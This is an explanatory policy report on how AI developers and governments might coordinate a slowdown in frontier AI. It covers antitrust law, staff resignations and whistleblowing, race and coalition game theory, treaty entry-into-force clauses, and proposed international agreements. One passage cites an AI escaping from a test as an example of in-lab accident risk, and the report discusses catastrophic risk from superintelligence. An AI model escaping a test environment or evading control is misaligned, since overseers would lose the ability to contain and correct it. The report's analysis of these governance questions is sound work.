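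Two cases against carmakers show that the law also covers agreements on research. In 1969 the US government sued the big American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and they settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding with Daimler to limit how well their systems cleaned diesel exhaust, although they had the technology to do better. Unlike these agreements, which made a product more harmful, an AI slowdown would aim to prevent harm. A judge might find that difference persuasive, but a company's lawyers would be reluctant to rely on it.

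Each developer can still lawfully decide on its own to slow down, even if it knows that others are considering the same step. Developers can also lobby together for a law that would slow them all. They can usually share safety tests and technical standards, so the regular meetings under the accord carry fairly little legal risk as long as nobody uses them to agree on release dates. *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of each other's models in 2025 and nearly agreed to stress-test each other's public models in 2026.

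The common offer to "slow down if our rivals do" can be legally risky. In 2006 the FTC took action against Valassis, a company that printed advertising inserts, because its chief executive had used a call with investors to describe the terms on which it would end a price war. Its only large rival could hear the offer, and the FTC treated it as an invitation to collude. A public call for safety rules is very different from an offer on prices, but a chief executive who named a date, a capability limit and the competitors who had to match them would be taking a legal risk.

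Government permission could remove much of this risk, but the form matters:

- A "business review letter" from the Justice Department states whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed agreement. The letter doesn't stop customers or state governments from suing.
- The Defense Production Act lets the federal government approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power in 2020 so that suppliers could coordinate deliveries of medical equipment.
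- Congress could pass an exemption written for AI. A state could offer some protection too, if its law clearly authorised the agreement and state officials actively supervised it.

A president's signature on a voluntary accord would not exempt companies from antitrust law. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not defend a price-fixing scheme by showing that federal officials had known about it and gone along with it. The New York lawmakers who asked developers for a joint pacing arrangement could not protect them with a letter either. Even if the United States granted an exemption, any company could still refuse to take part, and the exemption would not bind the European Commission.

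### Refusing, resigning and reporting

An employee can pass the test of changing "we must" to "I will". One engineer can promise "I will not train a model to do AI research" and keep that promise without asking anybody, though an American employer can usually dismiss someone who refuses lawful work.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention to AI risk surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026). By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. On 8 October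 the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff to leave, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026).

The usual reply to Bengio is that a company will hire less careful people to replace those who leave. Safety staff who stay can test models, argue with managers and report what they see, most of which they couldn't do after leaving.

Past departures partly support both sides. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google did not renew the contract, so the protest committed the company. But other contractors took over the work, and in 2025 Google withdrew its pledge not to build AI for weapons.

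Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's team working on how to control superintelligence, left in May 2024, and the company disbanded the team. No separate group replaced it, which was a worse outcome than the usual reply predicts. Daniel Kokotajlo's departure a month earlier achieved more. He had refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. After the press reported on these agreements, OpenAI stopped enforcing them and released former employees from them.

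Staff who leave a company can also speed up AI development. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021, partly over safety concerns, and built a company that now leads the public rankings. To avoid this result, staff who follow Bengio's advice would have to leave frontier development altogether.

None of these cases shows what would have happened if the same people had stayed. The effect of leaving probably depends on the job. An engineer who makes training more efficient slows the company somewhat by leaving, even if it eventually hires somebody equally good. When a safety evaluator leaves, the company loses a check and may save time by not replacing them. Bengio's advice seems stronger for the engineer than for the evaluator, who could instead stay and refuse to approve a model, particularly if the company's rules require that approval.

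Employees also have more leverage when many of them act together. The 2023 revolt at OpenAI worked because nearly the whole staff threatened to leave at once for an employer ready to hire them. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" were spread across several companies and did not promise to stop work. Their leverage may also be shrinking, since AI agents do more and more of the research they could refuse to do.

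Employees can blow the whistle without refusing work or resigning. California's SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing serious AI risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. An engineer with no safety duties may fall outside the main protection. A whistleblower also needs a specific breach to report, such as a team using a model in the second month of a nine-month delay.

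### The sample sentence for one developer

For Anthropic, the sentence can now name the people who would have to decide:

"Anthropic's board of directors must use its authority to manage the company to forbid it from using an AI model to develop AI until nine months after that model's training ended. The ban must take effect on the day the US government approves a joint agreement on the same rule between Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Amazon. If the board does not impose the ban, the Long-Term Benefit Trust must replace the directors it elects."

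Amodei could give the same order sooner, but the board could reverse it. The condition refers to government approval because a private bargain with the other five companies might break competition law. The threat at the end is uncertain. The trustees can remove directors but may be unwilling to, and the founders and employees may be able to overrule the trustees. A version for Meta would be shorter. It would name Mark Zuckerberg, and its last blank would need a regulator or a court, because nobody inside the company could remove him.

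## Working out how many must agree before anyone stops

The rule drafted for Anthropic's board would take effect only after five rivals had accepted the same rule. Some company heads attach a similar condition to slowing down. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind answered "I think so" when asked if he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei would also prefer a joint pause, but he said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes both men as evidence that each company would slow down only if its rivals did. Someone drafting a restraint needs to know when that condition makes sense and which rivals it has to include.

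### A game with two builders

Grace models the question as a game for two players. Each has 10 units of value and chooses to build advanced AI or to pass. Building uses up 1 unit. A player who builds alone takes the other's 10. But if either player builds, there is a probability *p* of a disaster that destroys both players' 10 units. Grace calculated the payoffs for *p* = 0, *p* = 0.5 and *p* = 1, and the same arithmetic works for any value in between.

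A lone builder gains 10 if there is no disaster and loses 10 if there is one. Building also subtracts 1 either way, so the builder's expected payoff is 10(1 − *p*) − 10*p* − 1, or 9 − 20*p*. The player who passed loses 10 to either the rival or the disaster. If both build, neither takes anything from the other, and each has an expected payoff of −1 − 10*p*.

| A player's choice | Rival passes | Rival builds |
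|---|---|---|
| Pass | 0 | −10 |
| Build | 9 − 20*p* | −1 − 10*p* |
| Build, when *p* = 0.5 | −1 | −6 |

When the rival passes, building is better only if 9 − 20*p* is above zero, so *p* must be below 0.45. When the rival builds, building is better if −1 − 10*p* is above −10, so *p* must be below 0.9. If *p* is below 0.45, each player builds regardless of what the other does, and both end up worse off than if they had both passed. If *p* is above 0.9, neither builds. If *p* is between 0.45 and 0.9, each player does what it expects the other to do.

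At *p* = 0.5, a player should do whatever its rival does. Passing when the rival passes gives 0 instead of −1, and building when the rival builds gives −6 instead of −10. Two players who trust each other to pass therefore get 0 each, but without that trust they get −6 each.

The table also shows how much a player must trust its rival for passing to be the better choice. At *p* = 0.5, passing is better only if the player thinks there is less than a 20% chance that the rival will build. At exactly 20%, both choices have an expected payoff of −2. The general limit is 2 − 0.9/*p*, which rises to 50% at *p* = 0.6 and 80% at *p* = 0.75.

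The three ranges call for different agreements. In the middle range, the parties mainly need to reassure each other, since neither wants to build while the other holds back. Below 0.45, each would break the agreement if it could, so the agreement needs a penalty. Hassabis's answer at Davos, "I think so," fits the middle range, although he may not have worked out any payoffs before giving it.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds the same three ranges in a more realistic model. Two firms can change their speed at any time, safety research advances at a fixed rate, and the risk of disaster depends on how far the leading firm is ahead of safety. When the risk is low, racing is stable and lasting restraint is not. At intermediate levels both are stable, and at high levels only restraint is. Faster progress in safety research makes restraint easier to sustain. The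 model doesn't show which range the real companies are in.

### What changes with other payoffs

Grace warns that she made up the numbers, and that human extinction is much worse than ten times the cost of building AI. Suppose the players care more about survival, so that each loses 100 instead of 10 in a disaster. A lone builder's payoff becomes 9 − 110*p*, so a player whose rival passes will also pass once *p* is above about 0.08. The upper limit, above which a player will pass even if its rival builds, stays at 0.9. The size of the loss doesn't affect that choice, because a player whose rival is building faces the same disaster whether it builds or not.

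That result depends on the assumption that two builders are no more dangerous than one. If the second builder added risk, the upper limit would fall, and a worried player would have more reason to pass even if its rival built.

The game also gives both players zero if nobody builds, so it leaves out the medicines and other benefits they would forgo. Players can't build slowly or spend money on safety either. Grace tried a model in which players divide their effort between safety and capabilities. In one of her examples, the rival puts everything into capabilities, and an AI built without safety work has a 7% chance of causing doom. The best reply is still to put everything into safety, because half of that work also makes the rival's AI safer. Grace doesn't think much of these models as forecasts, but uses them to show that plausible changes in the numbers can reverse the answer, so having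 a rival doesn't by itself justify racing.

People seem to copy their rivals in this sort of game. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants based their choices partly on what their opponent had just done. Those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. If companies behave the same way, the followers will be harder to bring into an agreement than the leader.

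### When the players disagree about the danger

So far both players have used the same *p*. Real developers and governments disagree widely about it, and in the game the less worried player usually decides the outcome for both.

Suppose one player puts *p* at 0.3 and the other at 0.6. The first will build regardless of what the second does. The second would prefer that both pass, but it expects the first to build, so it compares −7 for building with −10 for passing and builds too, even though it believes disaster is more likely than not. Only a player who puts *p* above 0.9 would pass regardless, and if the second player did, the first would build alone.

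The players' guesses about each other also matter. If both put *p* at 0.6 but each thinks the other's estimate is 0.3, both build, although an honest conversation could have stopped them. If one player really puts *p* at 0.3, talking about intentions won't help, but new evidence of danger or a penalty might. At *p* = 0.3 a lone builder expects to gain 3, so a fine of more than 3 for building alone would move that player into the middle range.

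Fudenberg and Koh study a related problem in *Racing to Ruin*, where each firm suspects its rival may be a type that never stops. If trust is low, both firms race until a disaster occurs. At intermediate levels of trust, they may stop immediately or race to the end. When trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

Better monitoring has a mixed effect in that model. A firm that can quickly see whether its rival has stopped may prefer to wait for the rival to go first, and if both wait, neither stops. Stopping becomes stable again only when detection is fast enough. But *Cooperating against Catastrophe* finds that restraint is also harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until release, because a firm that cheats can build a longer lead before its rival responds.

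*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) argues that an agreement between two countries lasts only while each still has time to respond to a secret advance by the other, and that they have less time when they are closely matched. Cheaper monitoring and a faster response can extend that time. Chinese models are about three months behind American ones, so an annual inspection would probably come too late.

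### The smallest group worth joining

Grace's game has two players, but the sample sentence names ten companies. Thomas Schelling, an American economist, studied choices like this in larger groups. *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973) starts with an ice hockey player who admitted that it was foolish not to wear a helmet but said he didn't "because the other guys don't". Schelling wanted to know how many people must cooperate for cooperating to benefit them even if everyone else refuses, a number that defines a minimum coalition.

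In the simplest case, each cooperator loses *c* and gives every member of the group, including itself, a benefit *b*. With *m* cooperators, each cooperator's net gain is *mb* − *c*, which is positive only if *m* is greater than *c*/*b*.

Suppose slowing down costs a company 6 units and makes each of the ten companies 1 unit better off. Then *c*/*b* is 6, so at least seven must join. If seven join, each gains 1, while the three that stay out gain 7 each. The members may resent this, but they are still better off than if nobody had slowed down.

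A group of exactly seven has some protection against desertion. If one company leaves, the other six only break even and have no reason to continue, so the deserter can expect to lose the benefit too. In a group of eight, a deserter can reasonably hope that the remaining seven will carry on, which would give it 7 instead of 2. The eighth member therefore helps the group survive a departure but also makes leaving more tempting.

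The three outsiders would not form a second group, because each would give up 6 to gain 3. Schelling observes that a coalition can be too large in this sense, if it leaves too few outsiders to gain from cooperating among themselves. The members must then tolerate the outsiders, pay them or pressure them.

Heal and Kunreuther (2004), in *Interdependent Security*, look for a different number, the size of the smallest coalition that would lead everyone else to follow. In the example with ten companies, no coalition does this, because a company always does better by staying out. A coalition could do so in the middle range of Grace's game, where a player who sees its rival pass wants to pass too. An organiser who has found seven willing companies should therefore ask whether the other three would then want to join or would stay out and benefit anyway.

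### Why one holdout matters more with AI

Schelling noticed that the important number is sometimes how many stay out. Shipowners who want a lighthouse need only enough members to share the bill, no matter how many other ships use the light. But whalers who limit their catch gain nothing if enough other boats keep hunting without limit.

In his harbour example, more than 40 ships at a time clog the harbour, and owners who join a scheme may sail only a third of the time. With 100 owners, 90 members put out 30 ships at a time and the ten outsiders add 10, which reaches the limit of 40. With 120 owners, all 120 have to join. Newcomers thus increase the number of members required, in this case by 30 for 20 new owners. AI has the same problem when cheaper training brings in new developers.

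Schelling also assumed, to keep the analysis simple, that only the number of cooperators matters, not who they are. This doesn't hold for AI, because the time gained depends on how far the nearest company that carries on lags behind. A minimum coalition for AI therefore has to include every developer close enough to spoil the result, and it may not need the others.

This requirement is strict in Grace's middle range. At *p* = 0.5, a company should pass only if it is at least 80% sure that nobody else will build. If it has nine rivals deciding independently, each would have to be about 97.5% likely to pass to meet that threshold.

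How much a partial coalition achieves depends on where the danger comes from. In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, risk depends only on the most advanced firm, so restraint by anyone else does not reduce it. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, assumes that every laboratory's research adds some danger, so a laboratory that slows down does some good even if its rivals continue. Gan's assumption suits accidents inside a particular company, such as an AI escaping from a test, while Fudenberg and Koh's suits a danger that appears only when somebody reaches a new level of capability. Both dangers may be real, and anyone who proposes a coalition without all the leaders should explain which one it is meant to reduce.

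Even on Gan's more favourable assumption, a single laboratory acting alone achieves much less than a common rule would, because its rivals slow down only partway. In Gan's main scenario, three racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule they take 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 4.1%. The 75% is an assumption from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, so these figures are not a forecast.

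Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord and finds that the accord would not change how much each company gains by going faster. Even if every laboratory had to spend a quarter of its computing on safety, the probability of catastrophe would fall only to 53.6%.

### More competitors, less caution

The number of developers can also change how each one behaves. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

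The model also includes enmity, *e*, which ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the model gives a simple result:

1. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*.
2. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, so the cut brings an expected gain of *εse*/*μ*.
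3. The team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case the cut adds *ε* to the risk of disaster. The expected loss is *ε*/*n*.
4. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which happens at *s* = *μ*/(*en*).

The probability of disaster is therefore 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if *μ* is at least *en*. With more teams, each has less chance of winning safely and so less to lose by taking risks. When *μ* and *e* are both 1, the formulas give these probabilities:

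| Number of teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everybody knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |
| 10 | 90% | 91% |

If an agreement makes several companies act as one team, most of the benefit comes once few teams remain. When teams have no information, going from ten teams to five lowers the risk by 10 percentage points, and going from five to two lowers it by another 30. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, though competition authorities might object.

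However, extra teams can make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. With *μ* at 10 and *e* at 1, the risk is about 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four opponents than against one.

Gan reaches a similar conclusion about numbers in a different way. In Gan's model, each laboratory has more reason to race as others join, because it bears a smaller share of the danger it creates. This is true even if the total danger at a given level of research stays the same.

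The table also suggests that teams are safer when they know less about each other, which would be a argument against inspections. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* qualifies this result. Teams may relax if they discover they are far apart, but cut more corners if they discover they are close. Armstrong and colleagues also have each team choose its safety level once, so no team can make its caution depend on a rival's. In an agreement to stop together, each party stops on the condition that the others do, and the parties can't keep it without information about each other. Inspectors could reduce the danger by confirming that a company is obeying the rule without publishing how good its best model is.

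### How three treaties set the number

Governments have faced the same problem with weapons and pollution. They usually deal with it through an entry-into-force clause, which sets how many states, or which ones, must ratify a treaty before it binds anyone. A state can then commit itself without the risk of being bound alone.

| Treaty | Ratifications required | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, 1996 | All 44 named states | Still not in force |
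| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | At least 11, representing two-thirds of 1986 consumption | In force on 1 January 1989 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | The United States, the United Kingdom, the Soviet Union and 40 others | In force on 5 March 1970 |

#### A list of 44 states

The test-ban treaty forbids all nuclear explosions. The 44 states it names took part in the negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors at the time. Negotiators wanted to include every state that might be able to build a bomb, so that none could stay outside the treaty while its rivals were bound by it.

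The list gave each of its 44 states a veto. Even if each had an independent 90% chance of ratifying, the chance that all 44 ratified would be only about 1%. Critics saw the danger at the time, according to Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later the comprehensive test ban treaty ctbt* (2026). India blocked consensus at the negotiating conference, so Australia had to take the text to the UN General Assembly.

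The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports that nine of the 44 ratifications were still missing at the end of August 2026. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified the treaty but revoked its ratification in 2023, which raised the number missing from eight to nine. Tonga's ratification in July brought the number of parties to 179 but didn't bring the treaty closer to taking effect, because Tonga isn't one of the 44 states. In 2010 the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation pointed out that some of the missing states had tied their decision to that of the United States, which is how players in Grace's middle range behave.

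The treaty has still had some effect. There were more than 2,000 nuclear tests after 1945, but fewer than 12 in the past three decades. All the confirmed tests since the treaty opened for signature were by India, Pakistan and North Korea, the three listed states that never signed. The other listed states have mostly kept to a ban that doesn't legally bind them, though some had already stopped testing before 1996, so the treaty doesn't explain all of the decline. The main drawback of the treaty not being in force is that nobody can demand the on-site inspections it provides for. The restraint is also fragile, since the United States and Russia both threatened in late 2025 to resume testing.

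#### A share of consumption

The Montreal Protocol limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Under *Article 16*, as published by the UN Environment Programme, it would take effect on 1 January 1989 if at least 11 states or regional organisations had ratified it and together represented two-thirds of the world's estimated 1986 consumption of those chemicals. Otherwise, it would take effect 90 days after they met those conditions. Enough of them ratified in time for the protocol to take effect on 1 January 1989.

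No state could block the protocol alone unless it consumed more than a third of the chemicals. The negotiators based these shares on a year that was already over, so no state could change its share by buying more or less. Under another paragraph, a regional organisation's ratification did not count in addition to those of its members.

In exchange, the protocol started without some large countries whose use of the chemicals was likely to grow. China and India joined only in the early 1990s, after the richer parties had agreed to help pay for substitutes. The delay was tolerable because a country with 5% of consumption did roughly 5% of the damage to the ozone layer.

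That reasoning fails for AI, and a copy of the clause would fail too. The United States has more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing power. Under a two-thirds rule, it and ten countries with hardly any AI chips could bring a treaty into force, leaving every Chinese developer free to continue.

#### A date in the past

The Non-Proliferation Treaty was meant to stop nuclear weapons from spreading to more countries. It treats states with the bomb differently from the rest, so the drafters had to define the first group. The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN disarmament office (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. That was 18 months before the treaty opened for signature, so no state could join the group by hurrying to test.

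Five states qualified, but the treaty could take effect once three of them and 40 other states had joined, which took about 20 months. France abstained when the UN General Assembly voted on the text in 1968, according to the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency. China did not yet hold its UN seat. If the treaty had required all five, it would not have taken effect until 1992, when France and China joined.

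The fixed date is a lasting problem, because countries that built nuclear weapons after it can't join the treaty as nuclear powers. India also abstained in 1968 and tested a bomb in 1974. It could join only by giving up its weapons, and India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined. Many states without the bomb also resent a rule that lets five countries keep theirs.

### A clause for the sample sentence

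The sample sentence asks Washington and Beijing to stop companies from using an AI model to develop AI until nine months after its training ended. An entry-into-force clause for that rule could borrow from all three treaties:

"This agreement enters into force 30 days after ratification by every state that, on 3 December 2026, was home to a company whose best public model was less than nine months behind the frontier. Those states are the United States and China. Once in force, the agreement applies to any company in a party's territory that meets the same test on a later date. A party may withdraw on four months' notice if a company in a state outside the agreement meets the test."

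The clause names the states that must ratify, as the test-ban treaty does, but it names only two. It uses a past date, like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so neither government can argue about which states belong on the list. The date fixes only which states must ratify, and the companies covered can change.

The notice period comes from Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). Finke imagines a state outside an AI agreement that gets enough chips to match the members and starts to build a data centre. The fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre so far is about four months, so members who can leave after four months should have time to respond. An outsider that rented finished data centres could move faster. The nine-month test gives some extra warning, because a company that had just met it would still be about five months behind when the notice expired, even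 if the frontier had not moved.

If France refuses to join, the agreement starts anyway, and nothing happens unless Mistral or another French company comes within nine months of the frontier. At that point the United States or China could give notice, or try to persuade France first.

If China refuses, the agreement binds nobody. This is a poor result, but the two-thirds rule would be worse for the United States, because American companies would hold back while Moonshot carried on. In Grace's game at *p* = 0.5, a player gets −6 when both build and −10 when only the rival does. The draft protects each country from the worst outcome by giving the other a veto.

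The best response to a Chinese refusal would also depend on the reason for it. If Beijing thought the danger was small, it might need evidence of the danger or a penalty for building alone. If it was worried but expected the Americans to cheat, inspections would help more. Washington could just as easily refuse. The US Senate rejected the test-ban treaty in 1999, and approving any treaty takes two-thirds of the senators present.

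Governments might hold back even before the agreement takes effect, as most signatories of the test-ban treaty have done. But seismometers in other countries can detect a nuclear explosion, while a company that gives its newest model a research task leaves no such trace. The drafters could have inspections start when the two governments sign, so that each could see whether the other was holding back before the nine-month rule bound either of them.

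## Comparing plans by the parties they name

The draft clause for the sample sentence has two compulsory members, the United States and China. Other plans to restrain AI would start with the United States alone, with one company, or with countries that have no frontier developer. Four plans published since 2025 cover this range. Each must specify who starts, who must join, who checks compliance, and what happens to those who refuse.

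### Washington and Beijing as founders

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty, would have the United States and China start the coalition. They would be the first members of an Executive Council that governs the agreement, and they could later admit other states with great power or particular influence over AI development. The drafters want a small Council because every extra member makes the agreement harder to change. They hope nearly every country will join the coalition, but most would have no seat on the Council.

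A technical body would coordinate the limits and the inspections. According to MIRI, the body could change the limits on computing at once if waiting would be dangerous, unless the Council objected. A country like France would therefore accept rules that others could tighten without its consent.

The drafters expect Chinese and American officials to assume that the other country is hiding chips, so verification wouldn't rely on owners to declare what they have. Intelligence agencies and police would search for chips using supply records, power consumption and tips from whistleblowers. Inspectors would then have continuous physical access to the chips. The US and China could also keep collecting their own evidence. Banned research is harder to spot than a data centre, so inspectors would interview researchers, and some organisations would have auditors working inside them. A credible suspicion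 could lead to an inspection within 24 hours.

A country that refused to join would lose its supply of advanced chips, and members could ban imports of its AI services. If any country, member or not, seemed to be moving towards superintelligence, the coalition could impose sanctions, then attack the project's computers, then seize or disable the hardware. A member that wanted to leave would have to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large chip clusters, and the others could still act against it afterwards. Leaving is much easier under the clause in the sample sentence, which lets a member give four months' notice and go back to building.

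The drafters admit that under their agreement the United States would give up its lead in AI, industry would bear costs, and inspections might leak secrets. Since the political will doesn't exist yet, they would start with transparency and other steps to build confidence, and add the heavier duties as support grew.

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the plan to wartime alliances to explain why rivals might agree. Winston Churchill, a lifelong anti-communist, sided with the Soviet Union as soon as Germany invaded it. In China, the Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to fight Japan. These examples are good evidence that enemies can cooperate when they fear the same thing. But Germany and Japan had already invaded, whereas Washington and Beijing would have to act before the disaster, against their own companies' projects. *The Coalition* acknowledges that people could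 object that the threat is neither clear nor external, and predicts that it will become clearer with time. The Chinese alliance also broke down once Japan had lost, and the civil war resumed.

### When some countries stay out

If members stop and an outsider carries on, the outsider might build superintelligence first. MIRI argues that incomplete membership can still be enough, provided that the members control the chips and are prepared to act against outsiders. The argument goes like this:

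1. The United States, China and their close allies, including Taiwan and the Netherlands, control every narrow point in the chip supply chain. If all of them join, no outsider can make the most advanced chips.
2. Members stop exporting chips to outsiders. They also inspect their own data centres, so outsiders can't rent computing power there.
3. The chips that outsiders already own wear out and become obsolete.
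4. An outsider with few chips can't finish a frontier training run in a reasonable time. If one looks as though it might, members disrupt the project.

This works best against countries that have few chips. On the estimate from customs records, about 72% of AI computing power has gone to the United States, 10% to China, and 18% to all other countries combined, which is more than China's share. MIRI accepts that any country with a very large number of advanced chips has to join, though the coalition could do without many others.

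Outsiders can also weaken the coalition without building anything dangerous. A member could secretly move its research to a country with no inspectors, and researchers could follow the jobs. Companies in member states would complain about foreign competitors with lower costs and lobby their governments to leave. MIRI's draft would therefore forbid members' citizens and companies from helping with banned research anywhere. It would also fund safer work for former AI developers, partly to make them more expensive for outsiders to hire.

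Joining would bring some benefits too. New members could use the coalition's computing power for approved purposes, and richer members would help pay poorer members' costs. The United States and China would pay for much of the monitoring early on, when there are the most outsiders to watch.

Better algorithms are a harder problem, because they let a country do more with the chips it has. The draft assumes the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls threefold a year. At that rate, a country with a hundredth of the computing power needed for a dangerous model would have enough in a little over four years. At the sixfold rate that Ho and colleagues estimated, it would take about two and a half. Both rates come from a period when the leading companies were doing the research, and an isolated country would probably improve its algorithms much more slowly. MIRI thinks such a country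 would need many years to cancel out the coalition's advantage.

MIRI doesn't claim that a partial coalition would remove the danger completely, since one successful project outside it would be enough to cause a catastrophe. Its historical examples support this caution. Iran's opponents have repeatedly sabotaged its nuclear programme, and sabotage can delay a project. But North Korea built nuclear weapons despite the severe sanctions that most of the world imposed after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The world has so far survived that failure, but MIRI believes it wouldn't survive a similar failure to stop superintelligence.

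### A coalition without either superpower

A middle power is a state other than the United States and China with some influence over AI or its supply chain. Another group of researchers has designed an agreement that such states could start on their own to stop anyone, including the superpowers, from developing superintelligence. A middle power can't win the race to superintelligence or end it alone. It could ally with the likely winner, but would then have to hope that the winner respected its independence and kept control of the AI.

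The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. The European Union and India would just pass both tests together. For inspections, the designers would borrow a system like the one in MIRI's draft, which members would accept for themselves and press others to accept. Their own contribution is a way of applying that pressure:

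- Members restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders, and imports of AI services from them.
- The agreement sets red lines for AI research in advance, with a penalty for crossing each one. The penalties rise from targeted sanctions to a broad embargo and finally to complete economic isolation.
- Members impose each penalty together, which makes it harder for an outsider to single one of them out for revenge.
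- In extreme cases, members treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

The designers hope that each new member will make joining more attractive to the rest. One superpower might eventually join to weaken the other, which would then face the rest of the world alone.

The coalition's strongest leverage would be the chip supply chain. ASML is Dutch, TSMC is Taiwanese, and two of the three large memory makers are South Korean. The two tests for starting the agreement don't measure control of this supply chain. A coalition of the European Union and India would include ASML's home country, but Nvidia could keep ordering chips from TSMC, which could keep using the machines it has. If Taiwan and South Korea joined, the coalition could stop the supply of new American chips, though developers could train for years on the old ones. These two countries have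 the most power over American AI, but they would also take the greatest risk by using it, because they depend on the United States for their defence.

The claim of self-defence would also meet strong legal objections. The UN Charter allows self-defence when an armed attack occurs. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 and claimed self-defence, the Security Council condemned the attack with no votes against.

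One critic objected that the United States could press the members one by one and make it attractive for each to leave early. China has its own methods. One of the designers called this a good point that they had not had time to address in the first version, and suggested very heavy penalties for members that defect. Such penalties might hold a coalition together, but they would also make a nervous government less willing to join. The designer also said that members' leaders must be deeply convinced of the danger. It would be easy to draw away a government with superficial motives, but difficult to tempt one that expects even the best kind of superintelligence to end its country's independence.

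The critic also argued that American or Chinese leaders might accept enormous economic losses for a chance at a decisive advantage if they thought superintelligence was two to five years away. The designer agreed, and hoped that economic measures would slow the superpowers down while middle powers became more serious about military deterrence. The plan would then depend on threatening two nuclear powers with force, which few of its likely members could do credibly.

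Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy for middle powers, thinks they should take on the more modest task of governing how people and companies use AI models, where they can do more. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) summarises his view that using these countries' regulation to constrain frontier development was always a marginal idea and is now counterproductive. He points to repeated delays in implementing the EU's AI Act and to an American government that treats control over its own AI development as a strategic necessity. He also argues that countries with no frontier developer bear AI's disruption and get few of its gains.

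Schwab and colleagues examined what 20 such jurisdictions, including the EU, have adopted. Only 22% of the provisions are in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction requires a model's developer to carry out an evaluation, and almost none of the evaluation bodies has the power to act on its findings. This supports Leicht's doubts about how much middle powers will do. It doesn't show that strict regulation would backfire, because middle powers outside the EU have hardly tried it. Part of his criticism also doesn't apply to the coalition's designers, who rely on trade rather than domestic regulation. His point about Washington applies to them more strongly, since a government that resents foreign safety rules would resent an embargo far more.

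Schwab and colleagues think that middle powers acting individually can build the practical mechanisms needed for treaties that bind frontier developers, but cannot write those treaties.

### American rules before a treaty

The AI Futures Project, a research group, has put national regulation and international coordination in two different orders. Its *AI 2040: Plan A* sets out an ambitious international effort to pace AI, in which countries coordinate before any of them has serious domestic regulation. On 5 August 2026, a week after the employees' letter, Lifland and colleagues suggested that in practice it may be good to start with American regulation and then extend it to other countries.

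In the August version, the US government starts and American frontier companies must comply. No foreign government has to agree to anything. The group offers four options and would mostly introduce them in order, from the simplest to the most difficult:

1. A temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those that a company keeps to itself. A regulator could enforce it by making companies spend all their computing power on serving customers.
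2. Minimum shares of computing power for outside customers and for published safety work.
3. The nine-month delay that the sample sentence borrows. The group would have the government choose either this or the minimum shares.
4. A maximum level of risk, which independent assessors would estimate for each company.

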